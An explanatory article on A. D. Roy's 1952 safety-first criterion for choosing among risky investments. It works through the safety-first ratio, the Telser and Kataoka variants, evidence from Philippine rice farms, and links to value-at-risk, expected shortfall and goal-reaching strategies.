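# Roy's safety-first criterion: choosing the option least likely to end in disaster

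## What Roy proposed and how to calculate it

Roy's safety-first criterion is a rule for choosing among risky options. The decision-maker sets a level below which an outcome counts as a disaster, then picks the option least likely to fall below it. The British economist A. D. Roy (1920–2003), who taught at Cambridge, proposed the rule in 1952 as advice to investors. It was part of the founding work of portfolio theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine assets whose returns are uncertain. Similar reasoning has since appeared outside finance, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to maximize the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. That advice is now disputed in the debate about AI.

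The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 50. The *standard deviation* measures how widely the outcomes spread around the expected value, and is the square root of their average squared distance from it. For the coin toss it is also 50, and for a guaranteed payment it is zero. *Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the chooser. Somebody who needs 40 to pay the rent may well prefer a guaranteed 45 to the coin toss, despite the lower expected value, and expected utility can represent that preference. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

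### Roy's complaint, and Markowitz's parallel paper

Roy set out his alternative in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*, published in the July 1952 issue of Econometrica. The description below relies on later scholars' accounts of the paper. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, describes Roy as unenthusiastic about expected utility on practical and philosophical grounds, and quotes his remark that a man in search of advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". The practical complaint seems fair, because the suggestion is no use to an investor who does not know his own utility function, and as Pav observes, real investors can rarely produce one.

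Roy asked the investor for only one number, the disaster level d, below which the investor counts the outcome as a disaster. Cruz Rambaud, García Pérez and colleagues (2005), in *Theory of portfolios*, call it the reservation return, which is perhaps a better name because the mathematics doesn't require d to represent ruin. An investor could set d at bankruptcy, at the return that just covers a mortgage payment, or at zero.

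Four months before Roy's paper appeared, the American economist Harry Markowitz had published *Portfolio Selection* in the *Journal of Finance*. The two men had worked independently and had arrived at the same equation. For a portfolio with a share x in one asset and 1 − x in another, it reads

s² = x²s₁² + (1 − x)²s₂² + 2x(1 − x)ρs₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two assets and ρ is the correlation between their returns. The last term carries the argument for diversification. When two assets do not move in step, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the portfolio can be steadier than either asset alone. It follows that an investor cannot judge an asset in isolation, because its contribution to risk depends on what else is in the portfolio.

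From there both men worked out the set of efficient portfolios, those with the lowest standard deviation for each level of expected return. Rubinstein (2006) explains in *A History of the Theory of Investments* that Markowitz then left the investor to choose from that set, whereas Roy recommended one portfolio, determined by the disaster level. Rubinstein also credits Roy with being the first researcher writing in English to stress that people care about bad surprises differently from good ones. But Cruz Rambaud and colleagues trace the criterion itself to earlier work on insurance companies, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1940.

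Markowitz wrote a book on the subject in 1959 and shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics. Roy published only one paper on portfolio choice, and it went largely unnoticed; Sullivan (2011), in *A.D. Roy*, calls him the "forgotten father" of the field. Markowitz did a good deal to correct this. In *The Early History of Portfolio Theory* (1999), he wrote that people often called him the father of modern portfolio theory, but that Roy "can claim an equal share of this honor". Rubinstein finds this charitable, but Roy's mathematics seems to justify it.

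### From the rule to a ratio

Write W for the uncertain outcome of an option, in money or as a percentage return. Roy's rule is then:

choose the option that minimizes P(W < d).

Applying this directly requires the probability of every outcome below d, which an investor seldom knows. Roy therefore assumed that the investor knows only each option's mean m and standard deviation s, and he looked for the most that could be inferred from these about the chance of disaster. Pav reconstructs the argument this way, as do Cruz Rambaud and colleagues.

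It starts from Chebyshev's inequality, a general result in probability theory. Whatever the shape of the distribution, so long as its standard deviation is finite, the chance that W lands at least a distance t from its mean is no greater than s²/t²:

P(|W − m| ≥ t) ≤ s²/t².

Now suppose that the mean lies above the disaster level, and set t equal to the gap between them, m − d. Any outcome at or below d lies at least that far from the mean, so the inequality covers all the disasters:

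P(W ≤ d) ≤ P(|W − m| ≥ m − d) ≤ s²/(m − d)².

Roy could not minimize the probability on the left without knowing more about W, so he minimized the bound on the right. Since m − d is positive, the bound is smallest exactly when

(m − d)/s

is largest. This is the safety-first ratio. It counts how many standard deviations separate the average outcome from disaster, and in practice applying Roy's rule usually means computing it for each option and taking the highest.

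The bound is crude, partly because Chebyshev's inequality also covers outcomes far above the mean, which are not disasters. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version, excludes those outcomes and gives the tighter limit s²/(s² + (m − d)²), but it depends on the same ratio and so ranks the options in the same order. Once s is as large as m − d, the original bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. In Roy's defence, Cruz Rambaud and colleagues point out that the bound errs on the side of caution, because the true chance of disaster can never be higher. This is more useful for assessing one option than for comparing two, since the option with the lower bound need not have the lower probability of disaster.

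The ranking is exact when returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The chance of disaster is then Φ(−(m − d)/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability, and it always falls as the ratio rises. Pav notes that the ranking is also exact for any group of options whose distributions have the same shape and differ only in centre and spread.

### A worked example

Take two assets and a disaster level of zero, so that any loss counts as a disaster.

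| | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 8 |
| Safety-first ratio at d = 0 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Chebyshev bound on the chance of disaster | 16/36 ≈ 44% | 64/100 = 64% |
| Chance of disaster if returns are normal | about 6.7% | about 10.6% |

An investor who maximizes expected value picks B. One who follows Roy's rule picks A, giving up 4 percentage points of average return to cut the chance of a loss by about 4 percentage points if returns are normal. The bound in the table is loose, at six times the probability under normal returns for both assets.

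Investors can usually mix assets, though, and Roy's paper was about portfolios. The best mix can be found on a chart of every available portfolio, with standard deviation on the horizontal axis and mean on the vertical one. The upper left edge of the resulting cloud is the frontier, where no portfolio offers a higher mean for the same standard deviation. A straight line from d on the vertical axis to any portfolio rises by m − d while it runs across by s, so its slope is the safety-first ratio. The steepest of these lines is tangent to the frontier, and the point of tangency is Roy's portfolio.

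Cruz Rambaud and colleagues give the general formula for the weights, which requires inverting the matrix of variances and covariances. When assets are uncorrelated, the weights are easy to calculate by hand because each is proportional to (m − d)/s². If A and B are uncorrelated, their weights are in proportion 6/16 to 10/64, or about 71% in A and 29% in B. This mix has a mean of about 7.2, a standard deviation of about 3.7 and a ratio of 1.95. The Chebyshev bound falls to 26%, and the normal probability of a loss to about 2.5%. The safest portfolio therefore contains a fair amount of the riskier asset, and it also has a higher average return than A alone.

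The construction fails if d is too high, because the frontier is a hyperbola and no line from d is then tangent to it. Cruz Rambaud and colleagues call the level at which this happens the critical return. It equals the mean of the portfolio with the lowest standard deviation, which is 6.8 for A and B. Above it, the ratio keeps rising as the investor sells one asset short (borrows it and sells it) to buy more and more of the other, and never reaches a maximum. The researchers suggest asking how much debt the investor will tolerate and choosing the portfolio that reaches that limit.

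### Riskless assets and the Sharpe ratio

Roy's original model could not include a riskless asset, such as an insured deposit, because a row of zeros leaves the covariance matrix without an inverse, but in this case the rule can be applied without the matrix. If the riskless asset pays more than d, an investor who puts everything into it has no chance of disaster, and the problem is trivial. In the example, a deposit paying 1 would beat A, B and every mixture that carries any chance of a loss. An investor who finds that answer absurd probably wants more than to avoid disaster, and Telser and Kataoka later proposed variants of the rule that try to accommodate this.

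If the riskless asset pays less than d, holding only that asset makes disaster certain, so the investor has to take some risk. If the investor can borrow without limit at the riskless rate, the ratio rises with every further loan, so again only a debt limit determines how much to borrow. In textbook finance, all investors can choose from the same mixtures of the riskless asset and the market, known as the capital market line. Cruz Rambaud and colleagues conclude that no such common line exists when investors have personal debt limits.

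In the borderline case, where d equals the riskless rate, the safety-first ratio is the mean return in excess of the riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation. This is the Sharpe ratio, probably the most widely used measure of investment performance. William Sharpe introduced it in 1966 to compare mutual funds. Roy had described the same quantity fourteen years earlier, and Pav attributes the name to Stigler's law, the half-joking principle that no discovery is named after its discoverer. Sharpe wanted a measure of reward per unit of risk, while Roy wanted a stand-in for the probability of disaster. Moving money between the riskless asset and a given risky portfolio scales m − d and s by the same factor, so in this case the ratio can be used to choose a risky portfolio but not to decide how much of it to hold.

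### When mean and standard deviation mislead

The calculations so far use only each option's mean and standard deviation, but two options can have the same values for both and very different chances of disaster. Suppose that asset A's returns are not normally distributed, and that it returns 8 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Its mean is still 6 and its standard deviation 4, so its ratio is still 1.5, but its chance of a loss is now 20%. If B is normal, its chance of a loss is only 10.6%, so choosing the asset with the higher ratio is a mistake. If A instead returns 4 with probability 80% and 14 with probability 20%, its mean, standard deviation and ratio are unchanged, but its chance of a loss is zero.

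Statisticians call this lopsidedness skew, which is negative when the long tail is on the side of losses and positive when it is on the side of gains. The ratio ignores skew, and can even fall when an asset gains a chance of a higher return. In Pav's example, an asset has a mean return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, so its ratio is 0.1 when d is zero. If the asset also gains a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 25% bonus, at no cost, the standard deviation rises proportionally more than the mean, and the ratio drops to 0.0995. This is a flaw in the ratio and not in Roy's rule, since a free bonus can never raise the probability of falling below d.

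Pav therefore works from the probability itself, defining a corrected ratio as the value that would give the true chance of disaster if returns were normal. He approximates it with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a standard series expansion that includes skew and higher moments. Under this approximation, an investor who follows Roy's rule likes positive skew only when the mean return over the whole holding period is more than one standard deviation above the disaster level, and prefers negative skew when the gap is smaller. This contradicts a common belief that investors always like positive skew. A negatively skewed asset pays slightly more than its average most of the time but occasionally makes a large loss. The frequent small gains matter most when d is just below the average, while the rare loss matters most when d is far below it.

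The gap in standard deviations grows with time, so two investors who agree on every fact about an asset can still rank it differently if one will sell sooner. In Pav's example, an asset has a daily ratio of 0.07 and a skew of −1. Over 60 trading days the corrected ratio is 0.0719, slightly better than the plain one, and over 252 days it is 0.0698, slightly worse. These differences are smaller than the error in estimating the ratio from data, and Pav ends by calling the corrected criterion "largely a quixotic pursuit".

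That conclusion holds for the setting he studied, in which many independent daily returns add up and the distribution of their total approaches a bell curve. It gives little reason to trust the approximation for a single large gamble like the lopsided version of A, where the error was large, and in such cases it is better not to use it. Norkin and Boyko (2012), in *On the Safety First portfolio selection*, replace Roy's estimate with a closer one based on what they call shortfall risk functions, and keep his geometric method with a different frontier. When the investor can list a finite number of scenarios, they find the safest portfolio by solving an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, which standard software can handle.

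Heavy tails cause a different error. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme outcomes are much more common than the bell curve implies, as they are for most financial returns. This can make disaster more or less likely than the normal formula suggests, depending on how far d is from the mean. Take Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed data, and scale it to a given mean and standard deviation. At a safety-first ratio of 1.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.0%, compared with 6.7% under the normal formula. At a ratio of 4, it is about 1 in 320, compared with roughly 1 in 32,000. Assuming normality therefore does little harm if an investor is worried about mild losses, but an investor worried about a crash could underestimate its probability by a factor of a hundred. If the tails are heavier still, the standard deviation can be infinite,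 in which case neither the ratio nor Chebyshev's bound exists.

Crashes are rare, so the historical record contains few of them to count. Jansen, Koedijk and de Vries (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, deal with this by modelling only the tail. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, implies that far out in a heavy tail, the probability of a loss greater than x shrinks roughly like a power of x, far more slowly than under the bell curve. The power, called the tail index, can be estimated from the worst losses on record, and the formula can then be applied to losses bigger than any yet seen. Jansen and colleagues tried the method on a portfolio of two stocks that earlier researchers had analysed by estimating the whole distribution, and their safety-first portfolios tended to put everything in one asset. Jansen (2001), in *Limited Downside Risk In Portfolio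 Selection Among U.S. and Pacific Basin Equities*, applied the approach to daily stock indices from 1986 to May 2000. He estimated a tail index for each market and used it to calculate the return that an investor would fall below only with some very small probability. He concluded that using tail information improves on Roy's criterion.

The corner solutions may come from how they are calculated, however. Stocks have heavier tails than bonds, and Hyung and de Vries (2007), in *Portfolio selection with heavy tails*, observe that safety-first methods therefore often recommend holding only bonds. They attribute this to an approximation that keeps only the leading term of the tail. Far enough out, the heaviest tail accounts for almost all extreme losses, so with that term alone, every share of stock increases the calculated risk and diversification does nothing to reduce it. When they included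 the next term, the recommended portfolio contained both stocks and bonds.

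## Setting the threshold and choosing among safety-first rules

Under Roy's rule, the investor chooses the disaster threshold d, and a small change in d can reverse the recommendation. For assets A and B, with means of 6 and 10 and standard deviations of 4 and 8, A has the higher safety-first ratio at d = 0. At d = 2 both ratios equal 1, and under normal returns each asset has a 15.9% chance of disaster. Above 2 the order reverses, and at d = 4 the chance of disaster is about 31% for A and 23% for B. An investor who raises d above 2 to be careful therefore ends up with the more volatile asset. A's returns cluster around 6, which gives much less protection at a threshold of 4 than at 0.

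A modest error in the threshold d does less damage when the investor can combine A and B than when he must pick one. If the two are uncorrelated, for example, the share of A in Roy's portfolio falls from 71% at d = 0 to 67% at d = 2 and 57% at d = 4.

A good threshold marks a point where the consequences change abruptly. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, calls d the survival level and assumes that an investor who falls below it must drastically change how he lives or operates, as in bankruptcy. In *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023), the economist James Roumasset describes a farming family that has to sell its water buffalo after a bad season. Without the animal, the family may be unable to prepare its land, and may then have to sell it or surrender the right to farm it. The few pesos that would prevent the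 sale of the buffalo matter far more than the same sum in an ordinary year. Many decisions have no such point, for instance when a saver would merely retire on slightly less. Any d is then somewhat arbitrary, so it makes sense to check whether a different d would change the choice.

### Telser's and Kataoka's rules

An investor who follows Roy's rule strictly will give up any amount of average return for the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster. The American economist Lester Telser avoided this by adding a second number, the probability limit α, which is the highest chance of disaster that the investor will accept. Under the rule named after Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, the investor discards every option that exceeds the limit and takes the highest mean among the rest:

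maximize E(W) subject to P(W < d) ≤ α.

A condition of this kind is called a chance constraint. S. Kataoka proposed another variant in 1963, in which the investor fixes only the probability α. Each option's floor is the level that its outcome will fall below with probability α, and the investor picks the option with the highest floor.

| Rule | What the investor fixes | What the investor optimizes |
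|---|---|---|
| Roy | d | Lowest chance of an outcome below d |
| Telser | d and α | Highest mean |
| Kataoka | α | Highest floor |

Suppose three options have a 2%, 4% and 12% chance of disaster and mean outcomes of 50, 80 and 120, respectively. Roy's rule selects the first. Telser's rule with α = 5% rules out the third and selects the second, while maximizing expected value selects the third. These figures aren't enough to apply Kataoka's rule, because its floors depend on the whole distribution of outcomes, not just on the chance of falling below one point.

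For assets A and B all three can be calculated. The table assumes normal, uncorrelated returns, with d = 0 and α = 5%.

| Rule | Share in A | Share in B | Mean | Chance of a loss | Floor at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | 71% | 29% | 7.2 | 2.5% | 1.13 |
| Kataoka | 69% | 31% | 7.3 | 2.6% | 1.14 |
| Telser | 39% | 61% | 8.4 | 5.0% | 0 |

Roy's and Kataoka's rules give nearly the same portfolio here. Telser's is much riskier, because the investor uses the whole risk allowance to raise the mean. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, prove that Kataoka's portfolio coincides with Roy's at exactly one value of α, the lowest chance of disaster that any portfolio can achieve, which is 2.5% in the example. At that α, Kataoka's rule gives a floor of 0, the same d used in Roy's rule.

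Telser's rule has a solution only if d is no higher than Kataoka's floor for the same α. For A and B with α = 5%, that floor is 1.14, so no mixture meets a threshold of d = 2. Calculating the floor first is a quick way to check whether a given d and α are achievable together. If the investor can sell short, setting α too high leaves both Telser's and Kataoka's rules without a finite solution. For this pair, that happens above about 33%, where selling A short to buy more of B raises both the mean and the floor without limit.

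Ding and Lu also compare the portfolios by their Sharpe ratios, with d as the benchmark, and find that Kataoka's portfolio always has a higher ratio than Telser's unless the two coincide. In the table, the ratios are 1.95 for Kataoka's and 1.64 for Telser's. This seems a weak reason to prefer Kataoka's rule, since Roy's rule maximizes this ratio, and a Telser investor has chosen a lower ratio to get a higher mean.

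Kataoka's rule becomes erratic when an investor can borrow at a riskless rate. *Objective Functions* (2002), a set of lecture slides from New York University, warns of "funny results" in this case. Suppose that an investor can lend or borrow at 1 and can also buy A and B. The best mixture of the two assets adds 1.68 of extra return for each unit of standard deviation. At α = 5%, each unit of standard deviation subtracts 1.64 from the floor, which is less than the extra return adds, so every further loan raises the floor and the investor borrows without limit. At α = 4%, each unit subtracts 1.75, which is more than the extra return adds, so he puts all his money in the riskless deposit. Few people could say with confidence whether their own limit was 4% or 5%.

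### Choosing the probability limit

A threshold can come from a balance sheet, but the limit α has no obvious source. In *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Development* (2024), Roumasset offers 5% as an example, by analogy with hypothesis testing, and says that the limit should reflect the decision-maker's ability to tolerate loss. Because the 5% is a convention, there is no reason to assume it suits a particular decision.

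The limit also means that a tiny difference in risk can outweigh any difference in return. At α = 5%, an option with a 4.9% chance of disaster and a mean of 80 is acceptable, but one with a 5.1% chance is not, even if its mean is 8,000. Arzac points out that this violates two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence, so no utility function can reproduce the choices of someone who holds α fixed. He proposes solving the problem for every value of α and looking at how much extra return each increase in risk would bring before deciding.

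Arzac adds a formula for that last step, which he takes from Markowitz. If an investor cares only about the mean and the chance of disaster, and accepts the axioms, he must rank options by

E(W) − k × P(W < d),

where k is a fixed penalty for disaster. Applied to the three options above, this gives 50 − 0.02k, 80 − 0.04k and 120 − 0.12k. The third option scores highest if k is below 500, the second if k is between 500 and 1,500, and the first if k is higher still. Choosing the second option because α = 5% therefore amounts to pricing the disaster at somewhere between 500 and 1,500. An investor who thinks that ruin would be as bad as losing 3,000 has set α too high. This is probably the best check on α available, though it does require the investor to put a price on disaster, which the safety-first rules had promised to spare him.

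A chance constraint can select an option that is not the best for any value of k. In Arzac's example, an investor divides his money between two risky assets, and Telser's rule selects one of three portfolios depending on α. Their chances of ruin are 35%, 55% and 75%, and their means are 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. With α = 60%, the rule selects the middle one. But tossing a coin between the other two would give the same 55% chance of ruin with a higher mean of about 1.0, so no value of k makes the middle portfolio best. Arzac shows that this cannot happen when returns are jointly normal and the means lie above d.

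### When no option is safe enough

With α = 1%, Telser's rule has no answer for the three options, since the safest of them carries a 2% risk. The rule doesn't rank options that fail the test, which is a serious gap for people who face high risks whatever they do. Lexicographic safety-first fills it. The name refers to the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Roumasset gives each option i a pair of scores:

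Wᵢ = (Vᵢ, Eᵢ), where Vᵢ = 1 − max[α, Fᵢ(d)].

Fᵢ(d) is the option's chance of falling below d, and Eᵢ is its expected profit. The decision-maker compares options by V first and uses E only to break ties. Because of the maximum, every option with a risk of α or less receives the same V of 1 − α, so reducing risk below α does not raise V.

At α = 5%, the three options have V scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.88. The first two tie, and the second is preferred for its higher mean. At α = 1%, the scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88, so the first option is preferred. The rule therefore works like Telser's if at least one option is safe enough, and like Roy's otherwise. According to Binswanger's *Attitudes Toward Risk* (1981), Roumasset's earlier work also contained a version that falls back on Kataoka's rule instead of Roy's.

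Roumasset recommends the rule partly because people could plausibly follow it. A farmer first screens out techniques that are too dangerous and then picks the most profitable of the rest, which is far easier than maximizing expected utility. But if every technique is too dangerous, the rule ignores mean profit, as Roy's does, and the farmer must take the least risky technique even when another is almost as safe and pays ten times as much.

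### Fertilizer on Philippine rice farms

Roumasset tested whether the rule could explain why Asian rice farmers often used less fertilizer than experts recommended. The farmers had quickly adopted new varieties, introduced in the 1960s and 1970s, that responded strongly to nitrogen fertilizer. Many economists argued that farmers feared losses, because fertilizer makes profits more variable and poor families cannot withstand a bad year. Governments have used the same argument to justify subsidized crop insurance.

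The data cover 67 farmers in the provinces of Laguna and Albay in 1971–72. Roumasset set d for each farmer using what he called a risk sensitivity index. He added up the household's necessary expenses, the cost of sending dependents to elementary school and any urgent debts. He then subtracted off-farm income, liquid assets, savings and the emergency loans the family could get at less than 100% interest, and divided the result by the number of hectares. The index gives the profit per hectare below which the family would have to sell assets such as livestock to pay for necessities. Starvation was not the relevant threshold, since farmers in irrigated areas were already safe from it.

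He estimated the chance of falling below d by combining field experiments, which showed how yields respond to nitrogen, with farmers' reports of how often their crops had suffered damage and how badly. For α the paper gives only a definition, the acceptable risk, and no number. Roumasset then calculated two amounts of nitrogen for each farmer, N* to maximize expected profit and N** to satisfy lexicographic safety-first, and compared both with the amount N that the farmer had used:

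N = −17.02 + 0.99N*, R² = 0.58

N = −14.99 + 0.95N**, R² = 0.53

R² is the share of the variation in fertilizer use that each prediction accounts for. Adding the fear of disaster made the prediction slightly worse, so Roumasset rejected the claim that this fear explains farmers' behaviour better than profit alone.

His explanation is that fertilizer made profits more variable but usually didn't make disaster more likely. For farmers with d above 400 pesos per hectare, more fertilizer reduced the chance of falling short, because a poorly fertilized crop would often have missed the target even in a decent season. For those with d between 200 and 400, the safest amount was typically slightly above N*. Fertilizer added to the risk only for farmers with d below 200, and their targets were so low that N* was safe enough anyway. As with assets A and B, a family with a high threshold may be safer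 with the more variable option.

The evidence is weaker than the word "rejected" suggests. The two predictions were the same or nearly the same for most farmers, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them, and Roumasset himself says that the safety-first model is not significantly worse. The result also doesn't show that farmers used the profitable amount. Taken at face value, the first equation implies that they applied about 17 kilograms per hectare less than N*, a gap that he later attributed to delays in learning about the new technology.

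The answer also changes with the definition of risk. Rosegrant and Roumasset (1985), in *The effect of fertilizer on risk*, estimated that moderate risk aversion could account for a 6.7% to 16.7% reduction in nitrogen use in some rice-growing areas of the Philippines. The 2023 paper is persuasive on a narrower point, that a more variable technique doesn't necessarily have a higher chance of disaster.

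Binswanger, who had run an experiment on attitudes to risk in rural India, complained that safety-first models are unusable until somebody can measure the target income, the probability limit and the distribution of the person's other income. The risk sensitivity index is a good way to measure the target income and a partial way to measure the distribution of other income, but how to measure the probability limit remains an open question.

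### Value-at-risk and maximin

*Value-at-risk*, a measure used by banks, is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. It fixes the probability and finds the loss, which is the reverse of Roy's rule. It equals Kataoka's floor with the sign reversed, so an investor who follows Kataoka's rule minimizes value-at-risk. If returns are normally distributed, the 5% floor is the mean minus about 1.65 standard deviations. The floor is −0.6 for asset A and −3.2 for B, so their values-at-risk are 0.6 and 3.2.

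Telser's rule fits the same scheme, because limiting the chance of an outcome below d to α is the same as capping value-at-risk at −d. Jansen and colleagues describe safety-first investing this way, as maximizing expected return under a limit on downside risk.

Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, counts both Roy's 1952 paper and the rules on how much capital financial firms must hold among the origins of value-at-risk. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission revised its capital requirements for securities firms so that they would cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer in the 30 days it would take to liquidate. Holton regards this as a rudimentary value-at-risk rule. It also resembles a chance constraint that a firm can meet without changing its investments, by adding capital so that it would take a larger loss to reach the disaster level.

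*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Binswanger identifies it as Kataoka's rule with α = 0, because the highest floor an option can never fall below is its worst outcome. It can't be used for normally distributed returns, which have no worst case. Where it does apply, it can lead to a very different choice from Roy's rule. Suppose that X pays 10 for certain, while Y pays 100 but has a 0.1% chance of paying nothing. Maximin selects X. Under Roy's rule, the choice depends on d, the minimum needed. Someone who needs 5 chooses X, which always pays enough, but someone who needs 20 chooses Y, because X is certain to fall short.

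In the second case Roy's rule is as extreme as maximin, because following it means giving up almost 90 of expected value to remove a 0.1% risk. The two rules differ again once X carries some risk. If X also had a 1% chance of paying nothing, the worst outcomes would be equal and maximin would rank the two options equally, but Roy's rule would select Y at either threshold. Telser's rule with d = 5 and α = 1% selects Y even when X is safe, because Y's 0.1% risk is within the limit.

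## When minimizing the chance of disaster gives bad advice

Roy's rule ignores how far below the disaster level d an outcome might fall, and anything that happens above d. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it can lead to choices that few investors would defend.

### When some disasters are worse than others

Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of defaulting, and an investor who puts 100 into it loses everything if it does. He could instead put 50 into each of two such bonds that default independently. The chance that exactly one defaults is 2 × 4% × 96% = 7.68%, and the chance that both do is 4% × 4% = 0.16%.

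| | One bond | Two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing more than 60 | 4% | 0.16% |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | 0 | 50 |
| Expected shortfall at 5% | 80 | 51.6 |

If any loss counts as a disaster, Roy's rule selects the single bond, even though splitting the money makes losing all of it 25 times less likely. If only losses above 60 count, the rule selects the split. The rule can give bad advice when an outcome far below the disaster level d would be much worse than one just below it.

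Value-at-risk has the same fault. The single bond loses money less than 5% of the time, so its value-at-risk at 5% is zero and it looks safer than the diversified pair. *Expected shortfall* corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For the single bond, that 5% is made up of 4% in which the investor loses 100 and 1% in which he loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, he loses 100 in 0.16% and 50 in the remaining 4.84%, so the average is 51.6.

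Bank regulators made this change after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the old international standard, based on value-at-risk, ignored losses with a probability below 1%. Banks therefore had an incentive to hold positions that were usually fairly safe but could occasionally lose very large sums. In January 2016 the Committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, estimated for a period of severe market stress. If returns are normally distributed, the new measure is almost the same as the old 99% value-at-risk (2.34 standard deviations from the mean, against 2.33), so the switch matters mainly when tails are heavy.

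Countries have been slow to adopt the new standard. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan had adopted it by 2024, and the EU will apply it from January 2027. The UK expects to apply the part that covers banks' own risk models from 2028. The US issued a new proposal in March 2026 without a clear starting date.

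The Basel Committee also limited how much credit banks get for diversification, because the benefits banks had estimated from pre-crisis data disappeared in the crisis. The benefit of splitting the money in the bond example could disappear in the same way. If the two bonds always defaulted together, the investor would still have a 4% chance of losing 100.

To use expected shortfall, an investor must name a percentage, and many people find it easier to name a disaster level, d. The *buffered probability of exceedance* lets them start from d, and is the share of worst cases whose average outcome is exactly d. Dang and Chen (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, give the example of a saver who regards $100,000 as the least she can retire on. If her worst 8% of outcomes average $100,000, her buffered probability is 8%.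 R. T. Rockafellar and J. O. Royset proposed the measure. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) explains that value-at-risk and the plain probability of disaster are inverses, so if expected shortfall improves on value-at-risk, the inverse of expected shortfall, which is the buffered probability, should improve on the plain probability.

For a loss of 60, the buffered probability is 6.7% for the single bond and 0.8% for the pair. For a loss of 20, it is 20% for both, whereas the plain probability is 4% for the single bond and 7.84% for the pair. So the buffered version no longer favours concentration. It is also higher than the plain probability. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), a paper on engineering safety, counts this as an advantage because it is more conservative. But an investor used to a 5% limit on plain probability would have to raise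 that limit. With normal returns and d = 0, for example, asset A has a plain probability of 6.7% and a buffered one of about 17%. Under normal returns both versions rank options by the safety-first ratio, so switching would not change Roy's choice.

Dang and Chen tested the buffered measure on pension portfolios, using a model fitted to 88 years of US market data. They compared it with expected shortfall for savers who recalculate their strategy at each date. At the same average final wealth, the buffered strategy did better in the worst and best cases but had noticeably lower median final wealth. Dang and Chen attribute the difference to the fixed dollar level, which keeps the saver's target from changing with her wealth.

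For many assets, the choice of risk measure matters less than it does for the bonds. *Comparing Downside Risk Measures for Heavy Tailed Distributions* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) shows that, far enough into heavy tails, the probability of disaster, value-at-risk and expected shortfall all rank assets in the same order. Roy's rule also favours diversification there. If two independent assets have equally large tails with a tail index of 3, splitting the money equally between them cuts the chance of an extreme loss to about a quarter of what it would be with either asset alone. These results are a good defence of the rule for an investor in shares who worries about a crash, but they don't apply to a bond that either pays in full or defaults, because such a bond has no heavy tail.

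### Gambling when disaster is likely

When d is above the mean of every option, all the safety-first ratios are negative, and a larger standard deviation brings them closer to zero. At d = 12, assets A and B fall short with probabilities of about 93% and 60%, so Roy's rule selects the riskier B. If there is also an asset C with the same mean as B, 10, and twice the standard deviation, 16, its chance of falling short is 55%, so the rule selects C. Choosing C instead of B makes the investor five percentage points less likely to miss the target, but lowers the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases from −6.5 to −23.

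Roy's original formulation may avoid this problem. According to *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012), Roy also required the expected final wealth to be at least d, a condition researchers commonly drop. None of the three assets meets this condition at d = 12, so the full rule recommends none of them, which seems better than recommending C.

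Chiu and colleagues studied an investor who has liabilities and can trade continuously. Without the condition on expected wealth, the problem either becomes trivial or turns into the pursuit of a target, and the solution is a highly leveraged strategy. With the condition, the usual method of solution fails, presumably because an investor could meet the condition with a minute chance of an enormous gain. The researchers therefore capped the funding level, the ratio of assets to liabilities, an idea they borrowed from pension regulation. This allowed them to solve the problem completely.

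Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, gives an insight into where the leverage comes from. He proved that maximizing the chance of reaching a goal by a fixed date is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a set amount if a stock or portfolio finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, give the resulting probability of success for an investor who can trade a single stock continuously and without cost:

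P(success) = Φ(θ√T + Φ⁻¹(v/g))

Here v is the investor's present wealth, g is the amount that would guarantee his goal if he put it in a riskless deposit today, T is the number of years left and θ is the stock's annual Sharpe ratio. Suppose he has 100 and wants 200 in four years, the interest rate is zero and θ is 0.4. He then has a Φ(0.8), or about 79%, chance of reaching his goal and about a 21% chance of ending up with nothing.

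In *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* (1999), Browne finds that the strategy has attractive features in a variety of economic settings, although it carries substantial investment risk. One attraction is that investors stop taking risks as soon as they can guarantee their goal. Krabichler and Wunsch applied the strategy, with a limit on borrowing, to past returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their investor was trying to turn $100 into $175 in four years. In one period, she secured the goal early and left the market before shares fell in 2022. In another, she stayed fully invested to the end and missed the goal.

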